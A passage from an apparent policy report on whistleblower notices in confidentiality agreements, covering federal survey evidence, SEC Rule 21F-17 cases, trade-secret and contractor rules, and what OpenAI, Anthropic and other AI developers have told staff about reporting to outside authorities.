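Federal employees have explained in several surveys why they did not report misconduct, and hardly any of their reasons concern contracts. In 1983, 69% of those who knew of misconduct did not report it, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO). The main reason, given by 53%, was that they thought nothing would be done about the problem.

The fullest later account is the U.S. Merit Systems Protection Board's *Blowing The Whistle* (2011), which compares surveys of more than 13,000 federal employees in 1992 and more than 40,000 in 2010. In the later survey, about 11% had seen illegal or wasteful activity in their agency during the previous year. Of these, 35% did not report it. A third told their immediate supervisor, but few went to the recipients the anti-gag statement mostly covers, with 5% going to an inspector general, 2% to Congress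 and 1% to the OSC.

The survey also asked everyone what would affect a future decision to report. These are some of the answers:

| Concern | Share affected to some or a great extent |
|---|---|
| Whether I had sufficient proof | 74% |
| Whether it might not be serious enough | 58% |
| Belief that nothing would be done to stop it | 54% |
| Effect on my relationship with co-workers | 41% |
| Being suspended, demoted or fired | 37% |
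| Not knowing whom to report it to | 33% |

None of the 21 concerns on the list mentioned an NDA, a duty of confidentiality or the risk of legal action, so the survey can't show that contract wording matters less than fear or futility. It does show that the other obstacles are large enough to keep many people silent even if their agreements were perfect. *Caught Between Conscience and Career*, a guide from POGO, a group that investigates government misconduct, also describes fear of reprisal and a sense of futility as the main reasons for silence in all sectors.

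The fear has some basis. In both years, more than a third of those who had reported something and were identified as the source said they had faced reprisal or been threatened with it. The MSPB also asked inspectors general what they would privately advise someone they cared about who was considering a report to an inspector general's office. Many would encourage it, but most added a warning about the possible consequences.

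Contract wording and fear of retaliation partly overlap as explanations, because an NDA gives an employer one more way to retaliate. An employee who talks to a regulator might fear both losing her job and being sued for breach of contract. The statement addresses only the fear of being sued. Protection against dismissal can matter even if contracts don't change. *Legal Protection Against Retaliatory Firing Improves Workplace Safety* (Johnson, Schwab and Koval, 2022) found that injuries fell substantially in states that stopped employers from firing people for whistleblowing or for claiming compensation for an injury. Because the rules also protected compensation claims, whistleblowing may account for only part of the fall.

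Knowing one's rights does not seem to be enough either. In 1992, 79% of federal employees said their agency had not specifically informed them of their rights if they suffered retaliation for whistleblowing. By 2010, 55% agreed that their agency had taught them those rights. Yet the share of witnesses who stayed silent fell only from 40% to 35%, which could be little more than sampling error. Better education may have affected what people did after a reprisal. The share who took no action fell from 45% to 26%, and the share who complained to the OSC rose from 2% to 9%, although only about 400 people in the 2010 survey had experienced a reprisal or a threat.

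The top two concerns in the table suggest that a different notice might do more good. Many employees seem to think they need proof, but the law requires only a reasonable belief. A sentence saying so would address a doubt that affects three-quarters of them, but the anti-gag statement doesn't include one. It does name Congress, inspectors general and the OSC, which somewhat helps the third who would not know where to go. It is harder for a notice to counter the belief that reporting is futile, but an employee who expects her own manager to do nothing may feel differently about an outside office.

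### Staff at AI companies

No sound survey has yet measured what AI company staff know about their reporting rights or how much they trust the channels open to them. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that campaigns to strengthen protections for AI employees, has designed a survey with Coventry University. It is open to staff of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic and Meta, and asks about the concerns they might raise, the barriers to speaking up and the channels available. AIWI plans to publish a report.

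The results will be useful but hard to generalise from. People choose whether to take part, and those with a grievance or an interest in whistleblowing are more likely to. Respondents don't have to name their employer, so AIWI has to infer whether they work at one of these companies from indirect signs, such as their answers to industry trivia. The survey's privacy terms could also put off cautious employees. AIWI promises "no metadata collection" but elsewhere says that, to catch false responses, it monitors metadata on how people complete the survey.

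Until then, the evidence on AI staff is indirect. *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?*, an article in Transformer, a publication that covers AI, pointed out that most OpenAI staff work at will, so the company can generally dismiss them without giving a reason, and that dismissed staff could lose lucrative future payouts. It added that the company's whistleblowing channels ran through its own legal team. These are plausible reasons for distrust, but they are a journalist's assessment, not a measurement of what employees think.

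AI staff may also resemble other employees in going to their managers first. Three-quarters of the people who received whistleblower awards from the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, had first tried to deal with the problem internally, according to *Call on AI companies publish your whistleblowing policies*, an appeal on the online forum LessWrong. That figure covers only people who reported externally and won an award, so it leaves out those who gave up after an internal complaint or never complained at all.

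### How to test the statement

It is hard to test the statement by checking whether reports increase after an agency adds it to its forms, because reports are rare. If 11% of employees see wrongdoing in a year and 5% of those tell an inspector general, about six in every thousand employees make a report. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission emailed the overdue notice to 1,379 employees in December 2024. At that rate, about eight of them would be expected to contact an inspector general over the following year even without the notice. An increase of 15%, like the one after OSHA's press releases, would have meant about one extra report.

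By the usual formula, a proper trial would need roughly 130,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a 15% increase in reporting within a year. It would need more if whole offices, rather than individuals, were assigned to each group. OpenAI and Anthropic employ far fewer people than that, but the federal government could run a trial that size.

Federal agencies can't lawfully give anyone an NDA without the statement, so a government trial would have to compare different ways of delivering it. One group could sign a form with the required text in its usual place. A second could sign the same form with a plain list added beside the signature, showing whom they may contact and what they may tell them, with a note that they don't need proof. A third could get the list when they sign, then again every year and when they leave. If the third group reported more than the second,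 that would suggest that timing matters as well as wording.

Researchers would have to test the statement against no statement in private companies, probably with fewer people and quicker measures. They could give staff a realistic NDA with or without the statement, record how long each person spends on it, and ask which of several disclosures it allows. They could then describe a case, such as a manager hiding a failed safety test from a regulator, and ask what the employee would do and why. The results would show which of the four steps the statement helps with, if any. However, people often say they would report and then don't.

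Either kind of trial should also count disclosures that the law does not protect, since a company will want to know whether the statement makes staff careless with real secrets. Cowgill and colleagues measured such leaks by giving recruiters a chance to pass the first company's confidential material to its competitor. They found no increase in leaks when they removed the noncompete and kept the NDA.

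## Which notices must private employers already put in confidentiality agreements?

No US law requires private employers in general to use the anti-gag statement, but three federal rules serve part of the same purpose. Only the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 calls for a notice in the agreement itself, which covers disclosing trade secrets to officials or a lawyer. Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) bans agreements that impede reports to the SEC, so in practice companies must write an exception into any broad confidentiality clause. Federal contractors may not use NDAs to block reports of waste, fraud or abuse, and they must tell current staff about this ban.

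### The SEC's ban on impeding reports

In 2010 Congress set up a programme that pays people for information about violations of securities law. The SEC followed it with Rule 21F-17, in force since August 2011. Under the rule, nobody may "take any action to impede" a person from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible violation, including by enforcing or threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The rule makes an exception for certain information about a lawyer's representation of a client.

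The rule prescribes no wording, but it works as a notice requirement because ordinary confidentiality clauses are so broad. A promise to tell nobody outside the company covers the SEC too, unless the agreement has a carve-out (a clause that exempts certain disclosures). The SEC treats a missing or defective carve-out as a violation even if the company never invoked the agreement. The rule also protects clients and consultants, and it binds private companies as well as listed ones. The 2024 complaint to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements relied on this rule.

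The SEC (2015) brought its first case over such wording against KBR, an engineering company. KBR had made witnesses in internal investigations sign a statement warning that they could lose their jobs if they discussed the matter with outsiders without approval from KBR's legal department. The SEC found no apparent instance in which KBR had stopped anyone from reporting. KBR paid $130,000 and added wording telling employees that they could report possible violations to federal agencies without its approval.

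D. E. Shaw, a hedge fund manager, did much more than KBR to inform its staff before the SEC intervened, but it paid a far larger penalty. From 2011 its new employees promised not to disclose confidential information, which included anything learned at work that could be expected to harm the firm. The agreement allowed disclosures required by a law or an official order, but the law rarely requires anyone to volunteer a tip. To receive deferred pay and other benefits, sometimes worth millions of dollars, about 400 departing employees also had to confirm that they had filed no complaint with any government agency.

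In March 2017 D. E. Shaw emailed all its staff that nothing in its agreements stopped them from going to regulators, and that they didn't need to tell the firm if they did. It put similar wording in its policies, some of which employees had to acknowledge every year. But it did not correct its employment agreement until 2019, or the release that departing employees signed until June 2023, when the SEC was already investigating. The SEC's *In the Matter of D. E. Shaw & Co, L.P* (2023) records that one former employee at first held back from talking to SEC staff because of the two documents. The firm paid $10 million.

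Congress was more lenient with federal agencies, which can keep enforcing a pre-WPEA NDA against a current employee if they send a notice. The SEC's stricter approach fits the evidence on how people treat contracts. An employee who signs a release when leaving, with a large payment depending on it, may well not remember an email from six years earlier.

### Carve-outs that fell short

A company's carve-out can also be too narrow. From March 2020 to July 2023, J.P. Morgan Securities asked retail clients who had received a credit or settlement of more than $1,000 to keep the settlement and the facts behind it confidential. The agreement let them answer the SEC's questions but not contact the agency themselves. The company paid $18 million, according to the SEC's *J.P. Morgan to Pay $18 Million for Violating Whistleblower Protection Rule* (2024).

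In September 2024, seven public companies settled SEC charges over agreements that expressly allowed signers to file complaints with government agencies but made them give up any financial reward for doing so. Davis Polk's *SEC brings whistleblower enforcement actions against seven companies* explains the SEC's reasoning that Congress offered the rewards to encourage people to report, so requiring people to waive them impedes reporting. Two of the companies also had consulting agreements that allowed disclosure to regulators only under legal compulsion and after notice to the company. The seven companies paid just over $3 million in total. *US SEC hits 7 public companies with penalties for violating whistleblower protections* (Prentice, 2024) reports that the credit bureau TransUnion paid $312,000 and Acadia Healthcare paid $1.39 million.

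The law firm Davis Polk warned that consulting agreements are especially easy to miss, because the company lawyers who review them often don't review employment contracts and may not know the rule. Federal agencies have the same problem with forms that no particular person is responsible for.

The investment manager Two Sigma had a carve-out too, but its separation agreements required departing employees to state that they had not filed a complaint with any government agency. Anyone who had already gone to the SEC had to either sign a false statement or refuse and reveal themselves as a whistleblower. According to National Law Review's *SEC Charges Two Sigma*, the SEC objected that the requirement could identify whistleblowers and cost them their exit payments. Two Sigma agreed to pay $90 million in January 2025. That sum is a poor guide to the penalty for a bad clause, because it also settled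 charges that the firm had failed to fix known weaknesses in its investment models (SEC, 2025).

In each of these failures, the company left the signer technically free to speak to the SEC in some circumstances but attached a condition that would make a sensible person hesitate. The anti-gag statement does not specifically mention such conditions, although a federal NDA that restricted reporting in the same way would probably violate the separate 2021 ban.

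### Enforcement since 2025

The SEC brought no more cases of this kind for 16 months. On 22 May 2026 it settled with the shoe retailer Foot Locker, its first such case under the current chairman, Paul Atkins, according to Debevoise's *SEC Blows the Whistle on Foot Locker* (2026). Between July 2020 and June 2024, about 148 departing employees, including senior executives and finance and legal staff, had signed agreements that let them take part in an SEC investigation but waived any award. The SEC's *In the Matter of Foot Locker, Inc* (2026) notes that the company began removing the waiver in March 2024, before the SEC contacted it, but overlooked some templates until June. The SEC knew of nobody who had stayed silent because of the waiver.

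Foot Locker paid $148,000, or $1,000 per agreement. D. E. Shaw's penalty came to about $25,000 per release, though it also covered the firm's employment agreements. Debevoise thinks the new figure of $1,000 per agreement may become a benchmark. At that rate, a company with 2,000 defective agreements would owe $2 million, which a leading AI developer could easily afford.

Troutman (2026) took the case as a sign that the SEC will keep prioritising whistleblower protection, while Debevoise expects fewer cases, limited to clear violations. Recent enforcement figures fit Debevoise's view better. The SEC charged at least nine companies under the rule between January 2024 and January 2025, but brought only one case in the next 16 months. Its enforcement cases of all kinds fell from 583 in fiscal year 2024 to 456 in 2025, according to National Law Review's *Key Takeaways from the SEC Division of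 Enforcement's FY2025 Results* (2026). That 22% fall is too small to account for the drop in cases under the rule.

The rule's legal basis is also open to dispute. KBR, D. E. Shaw and the other companies above all settled, so no court decided in their cases whether an unenforced clause "impedes" anyone. A critic writing in the National Law Review doubted that the SEC had authority to adopt the rule and called it "outrageously broad". He joked that, read literally, it would forbid an airline to delay a whistleblower flying to meet the SEC. A court could plausibly narrow the rule to agreements that a company has actually used against someone, but few companies would find a challenge worth the legal fees when penalties are at Foot Locker's level.

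For AI companies, the rule's scope matters more than the dispute over its basis, because it covers only reports of possible securities violations to a single agency. An engineer can use it to report that the company may have misled investors about its safety tests, but probably not to report only that the tests were inadequate.

### The trade secrets notice

Congress passed the Defend Trade Secrets Act mainly to let companies sue in federal court when somebody takes their trade secrets. The Act also gives whistleblowers limited immunity from civil and criminal liability under federal and state trade secret law (18 U.S.C. § 1833(b)). A person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if the only purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A person may also include the secret in a court filing made under seal. Somebody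 who sues an employer for retaliation may give the secret to their lawyer and use it in the case on similar terms.

The immunity is wider than the SEC rule in one respect, since it covers disclosures to officials at every level of American government about any suspected violation of law. An AI engineer could send a state attorney general the training records related to a suspected consumer fraud. But the engineer would have no immunity for giving them to a journalist or to the British government's AI testers, because neither are US federal, state or local officials. The immunity also doesn't cover reports of a danger that breaks no law, however serious the danger is.

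The immunity applies to liability under trade secret law, but the text does not mention claims for breach of contract. An employer that wanted to punish someone for a report might therefore sue over the broken confidentiality promise instead, although a court could refuse to enforce that promise on other grounds. The Act also does not excuse someone who obtained the material unlawfully.

Employers must give notice of the immunity in any contract with an employee, contractor or consultant that governs the use of trade secrets or other confidential information. The rule covers contracts signed or updated after 11 May 2016. Congress did not prescribe the wording. An employer can also comply by referring in the contract to a policy document that it has given the employee and that explains how to report suspected violations. This makes the notice easier to update, but an employee who reads only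 the contract will learn little from the reference.

An employer that leaves out the notice keeps its NDA and can still sue. But in a federal trade secrets case against an employee who wasn't given the notice, it cannot recover its lawyers' fees or exemplary damages, which are extra damages for deliberate wrongdoing of up to twice the ordinary award. If a company lost $5 million because an employee deliberately took its source code to a competitor, it could seek up to $15 million plus fees with the notice, but only $5 million without it. State law may still offer the same remedies to an employer that omitted the federal notice, according to National Law Review's *NDA Alert*. The omission doesn't directly benefit a whistleblower, because the immunity applies whether or not the contract mentions it.

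There is little evidence on how often employers include the notice. *Employers Beware*, an article the employment law firm Fisher Phillips published when the law was new, called the immunity provision "widely-overlooked". This is a lawyer's impression, and firms that sell contract reviews have a reason to suggest that contracts need them. Congress did not assign any agency to check for the notice, so an omission is most likely to be discovered when an employer sues. Researchers could get a partial count from the employment contracts that public companies file with the SEC, although those mostly concern senior executives.

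### The contractor rule

In a spending law for 2015, Congress extended the principle behind the anti-gag rule to organisations that take federal money. Agencies may not fund a contract, grant or cooperative agreement with an organisation whose internal confidentiality agreements restrict staff from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to a federal investigator. In January 2017, three agencies that write the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the government's purchasing rules, turned this restriction into a standard contract clause.

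FAR 52.203-19, *Prohibition on Requiring Certain Internal Confidentiality Agreements or Statements* (2017), bars contractors from making employees or subcontractors sign or comply with such an agreement. Contractors must tell current employees and subcontractors that any such restriction in an older agreement no longer applies, and they must put the same terms in their subcontracts. The clause does not affect SF-312 or other government forms for classified information.

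Contractors do not have to put a notice in the agreement itself. A commenter on the proposed rule asked for model wording, and the agencies declined to prescribe any. They did approve the commenter's draft, one sentence promising that no confidentiality provision would stop staff from lawfully reporting waste, fraud or abuse to an authorised federal investigator. In their explanation of the rule, *Federal Acquisition Regulation; Contractor Employee Internal Confidentiality Agreements or Statements* (Federal Register, 2017), the agencies also say that a contractor need not search out its old agreements, because a general notice overrides them, so an email like D. E. Shaw's would have been enough under this rule.

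The clause covers all of a contractor's employees, including those who don't work on the government contract, since they may still learn of fraud in it. It also applies to small purchases and ordinary commercial products. But it covers only reports about waste, fraud or abuse in the performance of a government contract, and only if they go to an official with authority to investigate, such as an inspector general. When a commenter objected that this left out Congress, the agencies replied that other statutes dealt with reports to Congress.

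An employee of an AI company could therefore tell an inspector general that the company had given an agency false test results for a model it was selling. But the clause would not help the employee report a dangerous model that the company had never offered to the government.

The law against retaliation by contractors, 41 U.S.C. § 4712, is broader. It protects employees who report gross mismanagement, gross waste, abuse of authority or lawbreaking connected with a federal contract, or a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety. They can report to Congress, an inspector general, the officials who oversee the contract, law enforcement, or a manager at the company who is responsible for investigating misconduct. An employee who suffers retaliation complains first to the agency's inspector general and can later sue. No employment agreement can waive these rights, and contractors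 must inform their staff of them in writing. A similar law covers defence and NASA contractors, and § 4712 does not cover work for the intelligence agencies.

This written notice is closer in content to the anti-gag statement than anything in FAR 52.203-19, because it covers reports to Congress and dangers to the public. But a contractor can deliver it separately from the NDA, so an employee may have two documents that seem to conflict and no sentence in either about which controls.

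The rule looks likely to last. The Defense Department also uses the clause to carry out a 2021 defence law, according to its *Solicitation provision and contract clause*, so at that department the rule doesn't depend only on yearly spending laws. The government has been rewriting the whole FAR since 2025, but the Department of Commerce (2025) told its purchasing staff that the rewrite made minimal deletions to the part on improper business practices, which governs when agencies use the clause.

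### Which AI developers are contractors

Google and Microsoft have held large Defense Department contracts for cloud computing since December 2022, so the clause very probably binds them. It is less clear whether it binds the specialist AI companies. In 2025 the Defense Department gave OpenAI and Anthropic agreements worth up to $200 million each, but these were "other transactions", which let agencies pay for prototypes without following the usual purchasing rules. Congress's 2015 condition names only contracts, grants and cooperative agreements, and an other transaction is by definition none of these. Such an agreement would bind a company to the clause only if the parties chose to include it.

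Ordinary sales are a more likely route. In August 2025 the General Services Administration, the government's central purchasing agency, announced deals to offer federal agencies both companies' chatbots for a dollar. A company that sells directly to an agency under a FAR contract is a contractor. If it supplies its product through a reseller for use under such a contract, it is a subcontractor, and the reseller must pass the clause on to it.

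Large developers often sell to the government through a subsidiary. OpenAI's defence agreement, for example, was with a company called OpenAI Public Sector. The clause binds "the Contractor" and its subcontractors. If the subsidiary signs the contract but the parent company employs the researchers, the clause covers them only if the parent is a subcontractor. The 2017 explanation does not cover corporate groups, so lawyers could reasonably argue either way about whether the clause applies to the parent's researchers.

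### What employers stand to lose

| Rule | When it applies | Required wording | Permitted recipients | Main penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal anti-gag rule | Any federal nondisclosure policy, form or agreement | Two sentences set by Congress | Congress, inspectors general, the OSC, and others under existing law | Usually an instruction to rewrite the document |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 | Any action that impedes a report of a possible securities violation | None, but a broad agreement needs a carve-out | SEC staff | A fine, up to $18 million in the cases above that involved only this rule |
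| Defend Trade Secrets Act | Contracts that govern trade secrets or other confidential information | Notice of the immunity, or a reference to a reporting policy | Federal, state and local officials, lawyers, and courts under seal | No exemplary damages or lawyers' fees in a federal suit against that employee |
| FAR 52.203-19 | Companies with a covered federal contract or subcontract | None in the agreement, but a notice to current staff | Federal investigators, such as inspectors general | Loss of federal funds |

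The SEC's fines have the best record of changing what employers do. D. E. Shaw sent its 2017 email because the SEC had brought ten cases against other companies in about seven months. Foot Locker began removing its waiver two months after the J.P. Morgan penalty, although the SEC's order does not connect the two. Publicity probably matters more than the size of the fines, since $130,000 means little to a company of KBR's size. After each new case, law firms send alerts telling their clients to check everything from consulting contracts to staff handbooks.

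But fines have not produced general compliance. By October 2023 the SEC had brought nearly two dozen cases in eight years, according to Regulatory and Compliance's *Words Matter* (2023), and at least ten more have followed. D. E. Shaw corrected other documents first and left the release, which had money attached, for another six years. The cases include only companies that got it wrong, and nobody knows how many others quietly fixed their agreements after reading about KBR, so the cases may understate how well the fines work.

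The trade secrets penalty affects an employer only if it sues, which most employers seldom do. The penalty should matter more to an AI developer whose model weights or training methods are worth billions, because it has good reason to want every remedy against a thief. Including the one-paragraph notice in the contract keeps those remedies available.

Contractors in principle face the largest penalty, since they can lose government payments, but the agencies that wrote the clause admitted that the government has "no insight" into when contractors make staff sign confidentiality agreements. Companies promise in their bids not to use restrictive agreements, and payment stops only after an official finds out about one and formally decides that the company broke the rule. Stopping payment would also hurt an agency that relies on a developer's model, so the threat is weakest against the suppliers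 that are hardest to replace.

An order to rewrite the form is the mildest of the four penalties, and federal agencies' poor record of compliance shows that it does little to prevent violations. A private company facing only that penalty would lose almost nothing by waiting for a complaint before correcting its agreements.

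## What have AI developers' agreements said about reporting to outsiders?

OpenAI has published the clearest assurance on record from a leading AI developer that staff may take concerns, including fears about a dangerous model, to Congress and government agencies without telling the company first. But the assurance is in a staff policy, and the wording of OpenAI's current contracts is not public. Anthropic has promised not to use contracts to stop people from criticising its safety work in public, but that is not the same as letting them disclose confidential facts. Much less information is available about Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft.

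### OpenAI's exit agreements

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked for two years on OpenAI's governance and safety teams, announced his resignation in April 2024. On 11 May he wrote on LessWrong that he had refused to sign the company's non-disparagement agreement, a promise not to criticise an employer whether or not the information is confidential. He believed refusing had cost him shares worth about 85% of his family's net worth. News outlets valued the shares at $1.7 million to $2 million.

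Six days later the journalist Kelsey Piper described the exit agreements in Vox. According to AIWI's case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, departing employees promised never to criticise OpenAI in public and never to mention that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or signed and broke the promise, risked losing vested equity (shares they had already earned). These terms appear to date back to 2017, and they stayed hidden partly because the people who knew about them had promised not to mention them.

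OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that the company would not cancel any former employee's vested equity. He apologised and said he had not known about the provisions that allowed cancellation. Vox then reported that OpenAI's senior leaders, including Altman, had signed off on them. In a memo to past and current employees, OpenAI wrote that it had never cancelled anyone's vested equity, whether or not they had signed the agreement. If so, the terms kept people quiet even though OpenAI did not carry out the threat.

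OpenAI also promised to drop non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit agreements and to release former employees from existing ones. It made an exception for agreements in which the company had also promised not to criticise the employee. Five people have said publicly that OpenAI released them, while a LessWrong post estimated that more than 500 may have signed such clauses. The rest may also have been released, since they would have no particular reason to announce it.

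These changes dealt with criticism but did not alter confidentiality obligations. Kokotajlo had turned down the exit agreement, but he wrote that he was "still not completely free to speak" because of what he had signed when he joined. A former employee can now call OpenAI reckless, but she may still be breaking her NDA if she quotes an unpublished test result to prove it. An anti-gag statement would belong in that NDA.

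On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked developers to stop enforcing non-disparagement agreements, set up anonymous reporting and support open criticism. They also asked companies not to retaliate against employees who share confidential information about risks, a protection that no anti-gag statement would provide. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, which it had opened that April.

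### The letter to the SEC

In a letter dated 1 July 2024, lawyers for anonymous OpenAI whistleblowers told Gary Gensler, then chair of the SEC, that the company had made employees sign illegal nondisclosure agreements to get jobs, severance pay and other money. They had already filed a formal complaint and supplied documents.

Legal Dive, a news site for company lawyers, quoted the main allegations, which were that the non-disparagement clauses had no exception for reporting to regulators, that employees needed the company's consent before giving confidential information to the government, and that they could not accept a whistleblower award. Aaron Nicodemus, the editor of Compliance Week, also reported an allegation that employees had to notify OpenAI when they communicated with regulators. Having to ask permission is worse than having to notify the company, but either would reveal the whistleblower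 to the company before an investigation had properly begun.

The lawyers' letter gives one side's account, but if it describes the agreements accurately, OpenAI very probably broke Rule 21F-17, because the SEC had already penalised other companies for similar terms. The SEC would not say whether it had received a complaint, and AIWI found no public record of any action. Five senators asked Altman in a letter that July to confirm that OpenAI had removed such terms, and in August Senator Grassley asked him how many employees had requested permission to speak to federal authorities.

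OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, replied that the company's whistleblower policy protected employees' rights to make protected disclosures, and that it had already removed non-disparagement terms from its departure process. Her reply did not address the allegations about prior consent and awards. The lawyers and OpenAI could both have been right, because the lawyers objected to the contracts while OpenAI pointed to a policy. D. E. Shaw, for example, had sound policies but also used a release that broke the rule.

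The lawyers also expected OpenAI to argue that it had since fixed its forms. They asked the SEC to make the company contact everyone who had signed the old version, tell them they could come forward, and compensate anyone who had lost severance pay.

### What OpenAI tells its staff now

OpenAI published its whistleblowing policy in October 2024, when it said it had "long had" one. OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2024) told staff that the company did not prohibit them from reporting to the SEC, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the National Labor Relations Board (which protects workers' right to organise) or any other agency that enforces laws or regulations. The policy did not name Congress, and the general phrase did not cover it either, because Congress does not enforce laws.

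In January 2026 OpenAI (2026) replaced this three-page document with a 13-page one. The new version tells staff that they are "always free to report concerns to an outside authority", need not notify the company in advance, and are protected from retaliation if they report in good faith. The authorities include the same three agencies, as well as Congress, the California Attorney General, and any other government body that enforces laws or may legally receive reports.

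The new policy covers danger as well as lawbreaking. Staff can raise an "AI safety concern", which is any good-faith concern that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, other people or society. Examples include weak protection against a known kind of misuse. Staff can also take "potentially catastrophic safety issues" to the California Attorney General. The policy defines good faith as a reasonable belief, which addresses the doubt about proof that many federal employees reported to the MSPB. The anti-gag statement does not address that doubt.

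The older text was more useful in one respect, because in 2024 OpenAI said that staff could "provide documents or other information" to agencies. The main text of the 2026 policy refers only to reporting concerns, and it lists taking documents outside the company's computer systems as a form of theft "unless protected by law". An engineer who wants to send Congress the test results, rather than just describe them, has to find out for herself what the law protects.

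The main text names only government bodies as outside recipients. The policy treats unauthorised disclosure to third parties, including leaks to the media, as misconduct. An appendix for the European Union explains that the law there sometimes protects staff who go to the press or a civil society group, for instance when they reasonably believe the public is in imminent danger.

When it announced the revision, OpenAI (2026) wrote that its confidentiality agreements still forbid current and former employees to reveal trade secrets, "subject to the right to make protected disclosures". The phrase suggests that the agreements contain some exception, but a reader can't tell whether OpenAI was quoting a clause or describing the law. Former employees have another reason to care which it was, because the policy covers people who work for OpenAI or provide services to it, and mentions former employees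 only in the European appendix.

AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) called the expanded policy the most comprehensive from any leading AI developer. AIWI had reviewed the earlier version with outside lawyers and academics, and found that the new one significantly or partly addressed eight of AIWI's 13 recommendations. Its main remaining doubt was whether the policy could be enforced. Since most OpenAI staff work at will, a promise not to retaliate may bind the company only where a statute already prohibits retaliation.

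### Anthropic's promise about criticism

Anthropic also used non-disparagement terms, though on a smaller scale. In July 2024, after the dispute at OpenAI, its co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote on LessWrong that the company had never tied them to vested equity. By AIWI's account, he also said that Anthropic had been removing the terms from its standard agreements since 1 June and would not enforce old ones against people who raised safety concerns. Anyone who had signed such an agreement could disclose that they had, although Anthropic would keep honouring mutual agreements, as OpenAI does.

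Anthropic has since made this a standing commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, its voluntary rulebook for managing catastrophic risks. The company promises not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage employees, former employees or job candidates from publicly raising safety concerns. It also promises that if it does offer an agreement with a non-disparagement clause, the clause will not prevent the signer from raising safety concerns or revealing that the clause exists.

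Anthropic's commitment goes further than OpenAI's policy in some ways, because it protects public statements and explicitly covers former staff. It also covers danger whether or not anyone has broken a law. But it applies to promises not to criticise, which are separate from confidentiality clauses. Under this commitment, a researcher who leaves Anthropic can say on a podcast that its safeguards are inadequate. The commitment does not specify whether she can show a regulator the confidential evaluation that convinced her.

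Anthropic's other published document on the subject is a December 2025 policy that covers internal reports by staff who suspect the company has broken its Responsible Scaling Policy. An expanded version in March 2026 added more reporting channels and a way to ask informal questions. AIWI pointed out that the December version was explicitly not a complete whistleblowing policy, since it left out other violations of law. The company's transparency page, updated in July 2026, lists three channels for safety concerns, all of them internal.

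Anthropic may have a fuller carve-out that it has not published. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) reports that Anthropic said in a survey that its whistleblower policy protected external reporting. The Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, grades developers in a regular index. AIWI reports that Anthropic got 10 out of 10 for an explicit statement that neither NDAs nor non-disparagement agreements can prevent safety-related whistleblowing. That statement is broader than the commitment in the Responsible Scaling Policy, which mentions only non-disparagement.

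### Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft

The same index gave Google 7 out of 10 on this question, the same as OpenAI, and gave Meta and xAI zero because they had not publicly disclosed any such protection. Google's score implies that the Institute found a relevant statement, but AIWI's summary does not quote it. The scores depend on public disclosure, so a company with an excellent clause in an unpublished contract would also get zero.

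According to AIWI, none of these three developers had published its whistleblowing policy as of January 2026. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), xAI said that its policy was not public because it applied only to xAI's own employees. This is a poor reason for secrecy, since OpenAI has published a policy that also applies only to people who work for it. Publishing a policy also lets job candidates read the terms before they accept an offer.

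AIWI's list of scores does not include Microsoft. But Microsoft, like Google's parent company and Meta, is publicly traded and has to comply with Rule 21F-17, so all three probably have at least a carve-out for reports to the SEC in their standard contracts or codes of conduct. An engineer could not tell from that carve-out whether she may report a dangerous model to anyone else.

Neel Nanda signed the 2024 open letter as a Google DeepMind researcher and still leads a team there. This is one small piece of evidence that employees can sign a public warning and keep their jobs, but the letter made a general argument, which is much safer than disclosing a particular test result.

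| Developer | Public assurance | Outside recipients | Danger without lawbreaking | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Staff may report concerns without telling the company first | SEC, two labour agencies, Congress, California Attorney General, other authorised government bodies | Yes | Policy; contract wording not public |
| Anthropic | No non-disparagement terms that discourage public safety concerns | The public; no agency named | Yes, but only for criticism | Policy; contract wording not public |
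| Google DeepMind | Some, judging by its index score of 7 out of 10 | Unclear | Unclear | Whistleblowing policy not public in January 2026 |
| Meta | None credited in the index | Unclear | Unclear | Whistleblowing policy not public in January 2026 |
| xAI | None credited in the index | Unclear | Unclear | Whistleblowing policy not public in January 2026 |
| Microsoft | Not among the companies AIWI lists | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

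### How close this comes to the federal statement

For a current OpenAI employee who knows the company's policy and wants to go to Congress or the SEC, the policy already does most of what the federal statement does for a civil servant. It is also easier to understand. The federal text refers to rights "created by existing statute or Executive order", whereas OpenAI tells people in plain English whom they may contact and that they don't have to ask first. OpenAI also promises not to retaliate, and the federal statement contains no such promise.

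The important difference is that the federal statement is in the agreement itself and gives the underlying laws priority over it. OpenAI's policy is a separate document and contains no statement that it overrides a confidentiality agreement. If the company's lawyers send an employee a letter quoting her NDA, and the NDA has no carve-out, she has to remember that the policy exists and judge which document takes precedence. The company can also revise the policy without her signature, as it did in January 2026, while changing a contract normally requires her agreement.

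One advantage of keeping the assurance in a policy is that a single revision reaches everyone who works at the company, including people who signed defective forms years ago. Federal agencies have struggled to reach people in that position. A developer could get the benefits of both a contract and a policy by putting a short carve-out in the contract and the details in the policy.

Anthropic's published commitment and the federal statement hardly overlap. The federal statement covers reports to officials and leaves the protection of public criticism to the First Amendment, which does not restrict private employers. Anthropic's commitment protects public criticism but does not mention reports to officials. Too little is public about the other four developers to make the same comparison.

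### The dismissals of October 2026

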